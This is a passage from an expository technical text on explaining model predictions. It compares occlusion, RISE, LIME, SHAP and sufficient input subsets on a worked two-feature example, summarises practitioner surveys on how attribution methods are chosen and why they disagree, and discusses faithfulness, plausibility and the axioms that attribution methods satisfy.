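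In occlusion, the user chooses the size of the patch, how far it moves each time and what to fill it with. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) ran occlusion with a 64-by-64-pixel patch that moved 8 pixels at a time. On a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, that makes 21 positions in each direction, or 441 runs of the model. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares patches from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels and recommends 35 by 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. The user also has to combine the results from overlapping patches into one map. The algorithm in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) adds each patch's percentage drop to every pixel under the patch, then rescales the map to sum to 1.

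In the two-feature example, removing either feature leaves the output at 1, so the scores are (0, 0), the same as for the vanilla gradient. A patch that covered both features would lower the output from 1 to 0, so patch size determines whether occlusion detects evidence that appears twice.

### RISE

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) removes many parts at once, at random. A pixel's score is the average output over the masks that keep it. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, Petsiuk and colleagues proceed as follows:

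1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 1 or 0 with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels, blending the values between cells, and cut out a 224-by-224 window at a random position.
3. Multiply the photograph by this mask, which darkens the areas where the mask is close to 0, and run the model.
4. Repeat with N masks and average:

φi = (1 / pN) Σn f(x ⊙ mⁿ) · mⁿi

Here mⁿ is the nth mask, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication with the image, and p is the probability of keeping a cell, set to 0.5. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for ResNet-50. They did not mask pixels independently because that would allow far too many possible masks to sample well, and because small scattered changes can shift a model's output erratically.

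Two of the four masks in the example keep x1, and the model outputs 1 for both, so x1 scores 1, as does x2. These scores add up to twice the model's output, which is not an error, because RISE doesn't divide the output among the inputs. If the model had a third input that it ignored, that input would score the average output over all masks, (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3/4, rather than 0, so RISE scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other.

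The scores also depend on chance, because the formula divides by pN, the number of masks expected to keep a pixel, rather than the number that did. If three of four random masks keep x1, its score is 3/(0.5 × 4) = 1.5. Using thousands of masks mostly evens this out, but Petsiuk and colleagues still found background noise in some of their maps.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the complicated one and uses its coefficients as scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the input into parts that a person can recognise: words for text, or superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) for images. They draw random masks over these parts, greying out the missing superpixels, and run the model on each result. Then they fit a linear model g to the outputs:

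g(z) = φ0 + φ1z1 + ... + φdzd

minimise Σ π(z) · (f(x with mask z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

Each zi is 1 if the mask keeps part i and 0 if it removes it. D is the distance between the masked input and the original, so masks that remove little get more weight, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls as D grows. To keep the explanation short, the Lasso procedure first selects K parts, and ordinary least squares then fits their coefficients. The user has to choose the parts, the number of masks, the distance measure, σ and K.

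Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and labelled 94 per cent of held-out posts correctly. For one post, the words LIME marked as important included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class, a flaw in the dataset that the high accuracy had hidden. With 5,000 masks, LIME took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and about 10 minutes for a large image network of the time.

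With all four masks weighted equally, the example has a simple solution. The average output is 1 when x1 is present and 1/2 when it is absent, so φ1 = 1/2, and by symmetry φ2 = 1/2. The intercept φ0 is 1/4. This best fit is wrong by 1/4 at every mask:

| Features kept | Model's output | LIME's linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.25 |
| x1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| x2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 |

The scores depend on the weights as well as the model. If σ is small enough that each removed feature divides a mask's weight by 10, both scores fall from 1/2 to 1/11. As σ shrinks further, the mask that removes both features loses its influence on the fit, and the scores approach occlusion's (0, 0). Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that occlusion, LIME and the kernel version of SHAP are all linear fits of this kind over different sets of masks. They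 also prove that an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood of the input must fit badly in another, unless the model itself belongs to the class of simple models used to explain it.

Ribeiro and colleagues note that the choice of parts also limits what an explanation can show. If a model labels any sepia-toned photograph "retro", no list of present and absent superpixels can explain that label.

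### SHAP

SHAP applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players and the output is the payoff. One way to calculate it is to add the features to the baseline one at a time, record how much each addition changes the output, and average over all possible orders. In the example there are two orders:

| Order | Change when x1 arrives | Change when x2 arrives |
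|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 1 | 0 |
| x2, then x1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With more features, many orders share the same comparison, so the general formula groups them by the set S of features that arrived before i:

φi = Σ over S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. Lundberg and Lee (2017) prove in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that only this formula satisfies a set of axioms discussed in a later section.

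The formula needs v(S) for every set of features. Each feature is either in or out, so d features give 2^d sets, which is 1,024 for 10 features, about a million for 20 and over a billion for 30. If absent features take values from a sample of 100 other records, every set needs up to 100 runs of the model. Some models allow shortcuts. In a linear model with independent features, the score is the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. For ensembles of decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values without going through every set, but it needs access to the trees.

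Otherwise the user has to sample, most simply by averaging over M random orders. In the example, a single order gives all the credit to one feature. With 100 orders, the score for x1 has a standard error of 0.05, so it would typically land between 0.45 and 0.55. Halving this error takes four times as many orders. Users can't check the accuracy of the sampled scores by testing completeness, because the changes within each order always add up to the full rise.

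Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, reaches the same values by regression. It fits LIME's linear model without the Lasso step and with different weights:

π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)], where k is the number of features kept

C(d, k) is the number of masks that keep k of the d features. With four features, a mask that keeps one or three has a weight of 1/4, and a mask that keeps two has a weight of 1/8. The empty and full masks have infinite weight, which forces the fit to match the model at both. In the two-feature example, the fit must therefore pass through 0 and 1, and the best remaining choice is φ1 = φ2 = 1/2, now with an intercept of 0. The regression gives the exact Shapley values when it is fitted to every mask. In practice the user fits it to a random sample of masks, and Lundberg and Lee found that this needed fewer runs than sampling orders for similar accuracy.

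Sampling makes the map vary from run to run. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the sampling step as a source of uncertainty in LIME, and Boggust and colleagues warn that repeated runs of LIME or SHAP can differ significantly. A radiologist they interviewed worried about this because a small area of a scan can decide a diagnosis. Fixing the random seed makes the map reproducible but doesn't remove the sampling error. Repeating the calculation with several seeds shows how large the error is.

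### Sufficient input subsets

SIS looks for small groups of features that are enough for the model's decision. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, start from a threshold τ that the output must reach, such as the probability at which a classifier accepts a label. The search then runs as follows:

1. Remove the feature whose loss lowers the output least. Repeat until none are left, and note the order.
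2. Starting from nothing, put the features back in reverse order until the output reaches τ. These features form one sufficient subset.
3. Remove that subset for good and search the remaining features again. Stop when they can no longer reach τ together.

With τ = 0.9 in the example, removing either feature leaves the output at 1, so the first step is a tie. If the software removes x1 first and x2 second, putting x2 back raises the output to 1, so {x2} is the first subset. The search then starts again with x1 alone, which also reaches 1, and returns {x1}. With neither feature the output is 0, and the search ends. Breaking the tie the other way returns the same two subsets in the opposite order.

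Unlike the other methods' scores, the result shows that either feature would have been enough without the other. This is useful to a lender with two separate grounds for refusal. Carter and colleagues found the same pattern in a beer review, where each of three separate groups of words was enough for a positive prediction about aroma.

For an input with 100 features, the first pass takes 100 + 99 + ... + 1 = 5,050 runs of the model. This is far below 2^100 because the search is greedy, but a greedy search may miss the smallest subset. Carter and colleagues prove only that no single feature in a subset is unnecessary. The subsets also cannot overlap. If either x1 with x2 or x1 with x3 is sufficient, the search returns only one of the pairs, because x1 is removed before the second search. If the model's output already reaches τ on an input made of average values, SIS returns nothing.

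### What it means to remove a feature

Most models can't accept an input with missing features, so removing a feature means replacing its value. The simplest replacement is a fixed value, such as grey, zero or the feature's average. This value is a baseline and has the same problems. For example, RISE darkens pixels towards black, so it cannot remove a region that is already black. Carter and colleagues preferred the average because zeros disturbed their models' predictions more.

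The alternative is to average the output over many replacement values. There are two main ways to do so, and they correspond to different definitions of v(S):

- The marginal way draws the missing features from other records in the data, regardless of the values that the remaining features have.
- The conditional way draws them only from records that match the remaining features.

The two agree when the features are independent. When they are correlated, the scores can differ a great deal. Suppose a lender's risk score is f = x1, where x1 is 1 for applicants who recently changed jobs and 0 for the others. A second column, x2, records a recent house move in the same way, and the model ignores it. In the lender's data, half the applicants did both and half did neither. For an applicant who did both, the score is 1:

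| Features kept | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 (job change) | 1 | 1 |
| x2 (house move) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The difference comes from the third row. Knowing about the house move does not change the model's output for a randomly drawn job history, but it shows that the applicant changed jobs. The marginal Shapley values are therefore (0.5, 0), while the conditional ones are (0.25, 0.25), giving half the credit to a column the model never uses.

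The marginal version has a different problem, which is that its Shapley values can depend on how the model scores inputs that never occur in the data. Suppose the model is changed to f = x1 + 10 · x1 · (1 − x2). Every real applicant gets the same score as before. The score differs only for someone who changed jobs without moving, who would now score 11, and the data contain no such person. The marginal method still includes this applicant in its averages, so its Shapley values become 3 and −2.5, while the conditional values stay at 0.25 each.

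Researchers disagree about which version to use. Sarpong and Commey describe one side as recommending marginal values for almost every purpose, because conditional values confuse association with causation. The other side objects that marginal values test the model on off-distribution inputs. Covert and colleagues favour conditional values, arguing that only these are consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Both sides have a point, since the two versions measure different things. Marginal values are better suited to a letter telling the applicant what the model used, because that letter should not mention the house move. Someone who wants to know which facts about real applicants go with a high score has reason to prefer conditional values.

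SHAP values may be based on either conditional or marginal averages. Lundberg and Lee define them with conditional averages, but these are hard to estimate, so they assume that features are independent and use marginal averages instead. They also offer a shortcut, running the model once with the average values filled in, which is correct if the model is also linear. The shortcut fails for the capped model in the two-feature example, where the outputs at (0, 0) and (2, 0) average 0.5, but the output at the average input, (1, 0), is 1.

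### Long prompts

With language models, running the model takes most of the time. Suppose a prompt has 20 sentences and the calls run one after another, at three seconds each. Occlusion needs 21 calls and takes about a minute. Estimating Shapley values from 100 random orders needs about 1,900 calls and takes about an hour and a half. Computing them exactly needs 1,048,576 calls and would take about 36 days.

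The usual first step is to score units larger than tokens. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a version of LIME for prompts of about 15 to 24 sentences. The method deletes random combinations of sentences, records a number summarizing the model's response to each shortened prompt, and fits a weighted Lasso model to the results, using the coefficients as sentence scores. Deleting a whole sentence usually leaves readable text, unlike blanking out part of a photograph, but a later "it" or "therefore" may depend on the deleted sentence.

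The right unit is sometimes smaller or larger than a sentence. *CafGa* (2025) presents a tool that lets users set the units, since a phrase such as "made it worth it" has a meaning that its separate words do not. Larger units require fewer model calls, but a single score for a paragraph does not show which phrase mattered.

Choosing the masks more carefully also saves calls. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses the responses so far to decide which combinations of segments to test next. The approach borrows from the problem of a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines without wasting money on the others. The method needs no access to the model's internals.

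Prompts often repeat information. If two sentences both say that a guest can't eat eggs, deleting either one may change nothing, and occlusion then gives both a score near zero, as in the two-feature example. Shapley values would divide the credit between the sentences, but they do not distinguish this case from one in which the model needs both. For x1 · x2 at (1, 1), where the output is 0 unless both features are present, the Shapley values are again (1/2, 1/2).

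Telling the two cases apart requires an additional score for the pair. Written in terms of the masks, the capped model is z1 + z2 − z1z2 and the product is z1z2, so the pair's coefficient is −1 in the first and +1 in the second. The number of possible pairs and larger groups grows very quickly with the number of features. According to *SPEX* (2025), earlier methods for scoring them could handle only about 20 features. *SPEX* extends this to about 1,000 by assuming that only a few groups matter and choosing masks that can identify them together. On long inputs, it reconstructed language models' outputs up to 20 per cent better than methods that score features individually. *ProxySPEX* (2025) uses the same idea but is designed to need fewer model runs.

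### The two-feature example compared

The table below lists the scores for min(x1 + x2, 1) at (2, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline for methods that need one. It omits Grad-CAM and XRAI because they apply only to images. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the function's rise from 0 to 1 differently because integrated gradients moves both features together, while Shapley values add them one at a time.

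| Method | Scores for x1 and x2 | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0 and 0 | How fast does the output change if this feature changes slightly? |
| Input times gradient | 0 and 0 | How much would this feature add if the slope at the input held all the way from zero? |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | About 0.08 and 0.08 | What is the average slope over noisy copies of the input? |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 and 0, or 1 and 1, depending on how the network is built | Which features reach the output through active units and positive gradients alone? |
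| Integrated gradients | 2/3 and 1/3 | How much of the rise comes through this feature as both move together from the baseline? |
| DeepLIFT | 2/3 and 1/3 | How much of the rise goes to this feature if each unit's change is shared among its inputs? |
| LRP | 0 and 0, or 2/3 and 1/3, depending on the treatment of constants | How much of the output traces back to this feature, layer by layer? |
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | How far does the output fall if only this feature is missing? |
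| RISE, uniform masks | 1 and 1 | What is the average output when this feature is present and the other is there half the time? |
| LIME, equal weights | 1/2 and 1/2, intercept 1/4 | How much does this feature add in the best linear fit to the four masks? |
| Shapley values | 1/2 and 1/2 | How much does adding this feature raise the output, on average over all orders? |
| SIS, τ = 0.9 | {x1} and {x2} as separate subsets | Which small groups of features are enough for the decision by themselves? |

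## How people choose a method in practice

Few users compare saliency methods on a worked example before choosing one. Boggust and colleagues interviewed eight people with experience of the methods: three machine-learning researchers, three developers of saliency methods, a consultant and a computational biologist. All eight had chosen methods for their popularity in earlier work. Two of them, a researcher and the consultant, also considered how easy a method was to implement. The interviewees rarely considered how the algorithms differed or whether a method suited their task, and they often worried that a different method would have been more accurate.

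The interviewees would have preferred to choose on the basis of formal evaluations, but found these tedious to piece together. A user has to read the paper that introduced each method and then every later paper that tested it. Boggust and colleagues reviewed 33 such evaluations and found that most covered only some of the methods, so two candidates may never have been evaluated with the same test. New methods also keep appearing. One interviewee, who designs saliency methods, complained of having no time to read all the papers, so a clinician or a lawyer is unlikely to do better. The interviewers were testing saliency cards, short standard summaries meant to remedy this problem, and they recruited some participants through their own professional network.

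A newer survey gives a more mixed picture. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners why they had chosen an explanation method. Eighteen cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 16 cited popularity and 10 cited rigorous research backing; they could give more than one reason. The survey also covered other kinds of explanation, but 24 of the 34 had used feature attribution. Between them they named 16 techniques, so choosing by popularity had not led everyone to the same method.

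These habits fit poorly with what users say they want. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language models and other text systems. The interviewees' main requirements for a useful explanation were faithfulness and simplicity, and 11 of the 15 were dissatisfied with their current methods. One reason may be that users can't easily check faithfulness, which leaves them little to go on except a method's reputation. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 of the 34 people did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Fifteen compared explanations with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility, and eight either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it.

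### What counts as disagreement

People who use several methods still have to choose among them when the methods disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed.

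All but one of the interviewees thought it pointless to compare the scores themselves, because LIME's coefficients and Shapley values are different quantities. They looked instead at which features ranked highest (21 people), whether each raised or lowered the output (19), the order of the top features (18), and the relative order of features they cared about (16). For example, one checked whether salary mattered more than credit score in loan decisions.

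Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare the k highest-scoring features, ranked by size regardless of sign:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Rank agreement counts only the shared features in the same position in both lists, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement counts only those that match in both position and sign. Pairwise rank agreement and rank correlation use any set of features the user selects. Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

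Suppose two methods explain why a model refused a loan, and positive scores count towards refusal:

| Feature | Method A | Rank | Method B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | +0.40 | 1 | −6 | 1 |
| Debt | +0.25 | 2 | +3 | 3 |
| Salary | −0.15 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Credit score | +0.10 | 4 | +4 | 2 |
| Length of residence | −0.05 | 5 | −1 | 5 |

With k = 3, the lists share bankruptcy and debt, so feature agreement is 2/3. Of these, only bankruptcy has the same rank in both lists and only debt has the same sign, so rank agreement and sign agreement are both 1/3. Neither feature matches on both rank and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0. Over all five features, the methods order eight of the ten pairs the same way, so pairwise rank agreement is 0.8. The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1, 2 and 0, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (1 + 1 + 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.7.

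Krishna and colleagues count a rank correlation below 0.5, or a value below 0.75 on any other measure, as a disagreement. By that standard, these two methods agree on two measures and disagree on four. An applicant would notice that the methods disagree about whether the bankruptcy counted against the loan.

### How often methods disagree

The researchers applied the measures to six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, vanilla gradient, input times gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. They used two tables, one of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each and one of 1,000 loan applicants with 20. On each table, they trained a logistic regression, a neural network and two kinds of tree ensemble, though the gradient methods could not run on the trees. They also tested methods on an LSTM (an older kind of text network) that sorted news sentences by topic, and on ResNet-18, an image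 network. None of these models is a transformer, so the figures may not carry over to current language models.

For the neural network trained on the defendant data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on more than one defendant. On the news sentences, rank agreement with k = 11 was below 0.1 for most pairs. Sampling error explains little of this, because the researchers increased the number of samples until the scores settled.

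The measures need to be compared with chance. Any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three, and random rankings would give an average feature agreement of 5/7, or 0.71, just below the threshold for disagreement. High feature agreement on the defendants therefore means little. Rank agreement is more informative for them, since random rankings would average 1/7. The news sentences averaged about 44 words, so a rank agreement of 0.1 is low but about four times what chance would produce.

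On tabular data, vanilla gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The first pair measures rates of change and the second measures contributions, so a user has to choose between them, but a low agreement score doesn't mean that either map is wrong.

On images, agreement between methods varied with the size of the features they scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored whole regions of a picture, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.90. For integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, the correlation was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that feature size explains the difference, but they compared different methods at the two sizes, so the choice of methods could also be responsible.

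### How practitioners settle a disagreement

The same study included an online survey of 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Twelve of the 25 had also been interviewed. Each participant saw five pairs of bar charts, and the charts in a pair used different methods to explain the same prediction by the neural network for the defendants. Participants said how far the charts agreed and, if they saw any disagreement, which they would rely on. In 68 per cent of responses, they judged that the charts mostly or completely disagreed. This figure doesn't measure how common disagreement is, because the researchers did not pick the cases at random. The main text says they chose cases with high disagreement, but an appendix says they chose those with the highest rank correlation.

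When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7 per cent of the time it was on offer and input times gradient 7 per cent. They answered "it depends" in 38 per cent of cases. Their reasons for choosing a method fell mainly into three groups.

Of the reasons participants gave, 33 per cent concerned the method's reputation, theory or date, without reference to the charts. Some of these reasons have merit. For example, one participant distrusted gradients because they describe the model only very close to the input, which is true. Others assumed a method was better because its paper was newer.

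In 32 per cent of responses, participants picked the chart that better matched their intuition. Choosing this way favours plausibility over faithfulness and could hide the faults that people use saliency maps to find. One participant noticed that input times gradient gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might point to biased data. If the network did rely on race, someone who chose by intuition might reject the chart that showed it.

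A further 23 per cent said that LIME and SHAP were better for tables. Industry participants gave this reason more often than academics did (26 per cent against 7.5 per cent). The convention of using these methods for tables makes sense for tree ensembles, which have no gradients, but the model in the survey was a neural network, so all six methods could run on it.

Participants had little choice but to use rules of thumb, because the survey did not let them run the model, change an input or calculate a faithfulness score. Some asked to see the feature values. A few reasonably answered "it depends", since the choice depends on whether they wanted a comparison with a baseline or a description of the model's immediate behaviour.

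Krishna and colleagues asked participants what they did when methods disagreed in their own work. Fourteen said they had met such disagreements. Seven of them used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five had no clear way to decide, and two proposed using a metric such as fidelity. The headline figure of 86 per cent who relied on ad hoc rules or were unsure combines the first two groups, which is 12 people out of 14. The answers are self-reported, and most participants probably knew more about the methods than a typical user does, because the researchers recruited through explainable machine-learning groups and their mailing lists.

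### Defaults and habits

A user who picks a method by reputation may also accept its default settings. According to MIT News' *New tool helps people choose the right method for evaluating AI models*, users often choose a method because a colleague has used it, and they typically run integrated gradients with a baseline of all zeros. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people, nine of whom named unclear parameter choices as a difficulty.

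That default can reverse a result on tabular data. Suppose a lender's risk score is 100 minus income in thousands, and the applicant earns 30 where the average is 50. Against a baseline of 0, which represents someone with no income, integrated gradients gives income an attribution of −30, which counts in the applicant's favour. Against the average, the attribution is +20, which makes low income a reason for refusal. Many data scientists rescale each column so that its average becomes 0, and the all-zero default then represents the average applicant. Two analysts using the same method and the same default could therefore report opposite signs if only one of them rescales the data.

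Availability also shapes what people use. Of the 11 saliency methods that Boggust and colleagues timed, six came from a single software library, Captum, and the other five came from Google's library or from code published by each method's inventors. Running every method at its default settings was a sensible way to compare speeds, but the times may differ for a user who has to tune a method. A radiologist the researchers interviewed worried that software vendors might not set important parameters properly for medical images, because developers tune them on research datasets that look quite different.

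Researchers sometimes cite popularity in their papers as a reason for choosing a method. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require of explanations under European data-protection law, justifies its use of SHAP partly by calling it state of the art and "very often used". This is reasonable for that study, since it makes sense to show experts the kind of explanation they are likely to meet. But every such choice makes the method more common, which the next researcher may take as further evidence in its favour.

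Two reviews of the explainability literature suggest that someone choosing a method will usually not learn from the paper that proposed it whether it helps people. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It labelled 77 per cent as proposing a new method, 56 per cent as claiming to evaluate faithfulness and 11 per cent as including a user study. Its answers matched the researchers' in 88 per cent of a sample of 25. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) covers a much wider literature and reports human evaluations in 128 of 18,254 papers (0.7 per cent). It may have missed some, because it examined only the 253 papers that explicitly mentioned terms such as "user experiments".

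### When popularity is a reasonable guide

Choosing a method because it is popular can be reasonable. Many people have run its software, so serious bugs are more likely to have been found, and colleagues may already know how to read its output. Researchers have also had more reason to look for its failures. Boggust and colleagues found many more published tests of integrated gradients than of SIS. Integrated gradients did badly on some of them, but a user can plan around a known weakness. A little-used method may have no recorded failures only because nobody has tested it.

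Of the 34 people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 26 said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. The researchers acknowledge that satisfied users may have been more willing to answer. They also cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which some practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations that they misunderstood and misused.

A method's popularity is better evidence that its software works than that the method suits the question. It also leaves some choices open. For example, a lender who picks SHAP because other lenders use it still has to decide between marginal and conditional values, which determines whether a column that the model ignores can get any credit.

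## The case for faithfulness as the single standard

A method's popularity is weak evidence that its maps are faithful to the model, and some researchers think faithfulness alone should determine which method to use. They argue that developers and clinicians treat a saliency map as evidence of why a model made a mistake or reached a diagnosis. If the map misrepresents the model, that evidence is false, and making the map sharper or easier to read only makes people more likely to act on it. On this view, readability matters only when choosing among faithful methods.

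*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues that most uses of explanations require faithfulness, especially when the explanation serves as evidence of why a model behaved as it did. An unfaithful saliency map could lead a clinician to rely on the model for the wrong reasons, or a developer to try to fix a fault that doesn't exist. The law also requires credit notices to be accurate.

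### Why plausibility is not enough

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should define and test faithfulness separately from plausibility. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because nothing about it would make the judge suspicious.

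They also imagine a tool that is useful but completely unfaithful. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users make better decisions because they trust the sensible-looking maps and distrust the odd ones, even though the highlighted words and punctuation had no special role in any of the answers.

Jacovi and Goldberg reject three kinds of evidence for faithfulness: people's opinions of a saliency map, human labels, and users' performance on a task. If people understood the model well enough to judge whether a map was faithful, they wouldn't need the map.

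The imaginary tool could satisfy someone who cares only about better decisions. But it only warns users while appearing to explain the model, and a developer who used the same maps to repair the model would be investigating random words. The example shows that a map can be useful without being faithful. Whether faithfulness should always take priority depends on what the user wants to do with the map.

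### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Demanding perfect faithfulness would rule out every method. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", because an explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong about it somewhere. They consider it unproductive to keep rejecting methods because of single counterexamples, and suggest asking instead how faithful a method is for a particular model and task or a particular group of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for a model that rates film reviews but not for one that answers questions.

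*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness as a matter of degree. The user chooses a set of interventions, such as removing a word, and a tolerance ξ. The scores are faithful if the changes they predict are within ξ of the changes in the model's output.

The two-feature example, min(x1 + x2, 1) at (2, 1), shows why some tolerance is necessary. Resetting either feature alone to 0 doesn't change the output, but resetting both lowers it by 1. If the predicted drop is the sum of the removed features' scores, the first two results require both scores to be 0 and the third requires them to sum to 1, so no pair of scores fits all three. The closest pair is (1/3, 1/3), which gives a prediction that is off by 1/3 each time. Jacovi and Goldberg note that heatmaps assume parts of an input contribute independently, which is false for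 this function.

Madsen and colleagues add a second condition, that the model's training must have covered the altered inputs. Otherwise the change in output may only reflect how the model handles off-distribution inputs. They argue that methods applied to an ordinary model can't guarantee either condition. They therefore trained a language model on text with masked words, so that missing words would be familiar to it. Their team, Guide Labs, builds such models and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the problem with off-distribution inputs is real.

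### Six axioms

Researchers have turned these comparisons into numerical metrics, but a metric gives results only for the models and inputs tested. Sundararajan and colleagues instead listed properties that any good method should have and looked for a method that provably has them for every model. In the table, f and g are models, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and φi(f) is the score of feature i for model f.

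| Axiom | Formal statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Σ φi(f) = f(x) − f(x′) | The scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. |
| Sensitivity axiom | If x and x′ differ only in feature i, and f(x) ≠ f(x′), then φi(f) ≠ 0 | A feature that changed the output by itself gets some credit or blame. |
| Implementation invariance | If f(z) = g(z) for every input z, then φ(f) = φ(g) | Two networks that always give the same output get the same scores, however they are built. |
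| Linearity | φ(af + bg) = aφ(f) + bφ(g) for any numbers a and b | If a lender averages two models, the scores for the average are the average of their scores. |
| Symmetry | If swapping features i and j never changes f, and xi = xj and x′i = x′j, then φi(f) = φj(f) | Features with the same role and the same values get the same score. |
| Dummy | If f never varies with feature i, then φi(f) = 0 | A feature that the model ignores gets nothing. |

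Implementation invariance closely resembles a common assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify in their survey of how researchers test faithfulness. The assumption is that models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions must be unfaithful. This is debatable because two networks can reach the same outputs by different calculations. A user who wants to know about those calculations may not want a method to satisfy implementation invariance.

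The next table shows whether three methods satisfy the axioms for the capped model with the baseline (0, 0). Some rows need a different input because an axiom applies only when its conditions hold. For example, the sensitivity axiom does not apply at (2, 1), because both features differ from the baseline.

| Axiom | Case | Vanilla gradient | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
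| Completeness | Input (2, 1), where the output rises by 1 | 0 + 0 = 0, fails | 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 |
| Sensitivity axiom | Input (2, 0), where only x1 changed and the output rose by 1 | x1 gets 0, fails | x1 gets 1 | x1 gets 1 |
| Implementation invariance | Input (2, 1), with the one-ReLU and two-ReLU networks | (0, 0) for both | (2/3, 1/3) for both | (1/2, 1/2) for both |
| Linearity | Input (2, 1), with f written as (x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | (1, 1) − (1, 1) = (0, 0) | (2, 1) − (4/3, 2/3) = (2/3, 1/3) | (2, 1) − (3/2, 1/2) = (1/2, 1/2) |
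| Symmetry | Input (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Dummy | A third feature that the model ignores | It gets 0 | It gets 0 | It gets 0 |

Showing that a method always satisfies an axiom requires a proof, though one counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give short proofs for integrated gradients. The method is implementation invariant because it depends only on the function's derivatives. It is linear because derivatives and integrals are linear. If the model ignores a feature, the derivative with respect to that feature is zero everywhere, so the feature's attribution is zero. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus for line integrals, which states that the changes in a function along a path add up to the difference between its values at the two ends.

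Completeness does not imply the sensitivity axiom for methods in general, as Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*. Sundararajan and colleagues had treated sensitivity as a consequence of completeness. For example, a method could give scores of (0, 1) for the input (2, 0). The scores would sum correctly but give all the credit to the feature that did not change from the baseline.

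Vanilla gradient scores correctly describe how small changes to the input affect the output. They fail completeness and the sensitivity axiom because both concern how much each input feature contributes to the output's change from a baseline. Rejecting the method on these grounds assumes that a saliency map should measure those contributions rather than the effect of small changes.

### The uniqueness of Shapley values

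Axioms would settle the choice if exactly one method satisfied them. Lloyd Shapley proved a result of this kind in 1953. Given the payoff v(S) for every set of features S, with v(none) = 0, only the Shapley value satisfies the completeness, symmetry, linearity and dummy axioms.

The proof, which Sarpong and Commey outline, works by splitting v into simple payoffs that the axioms can divide in only one way. The capped model's v is the sum of three such parts:

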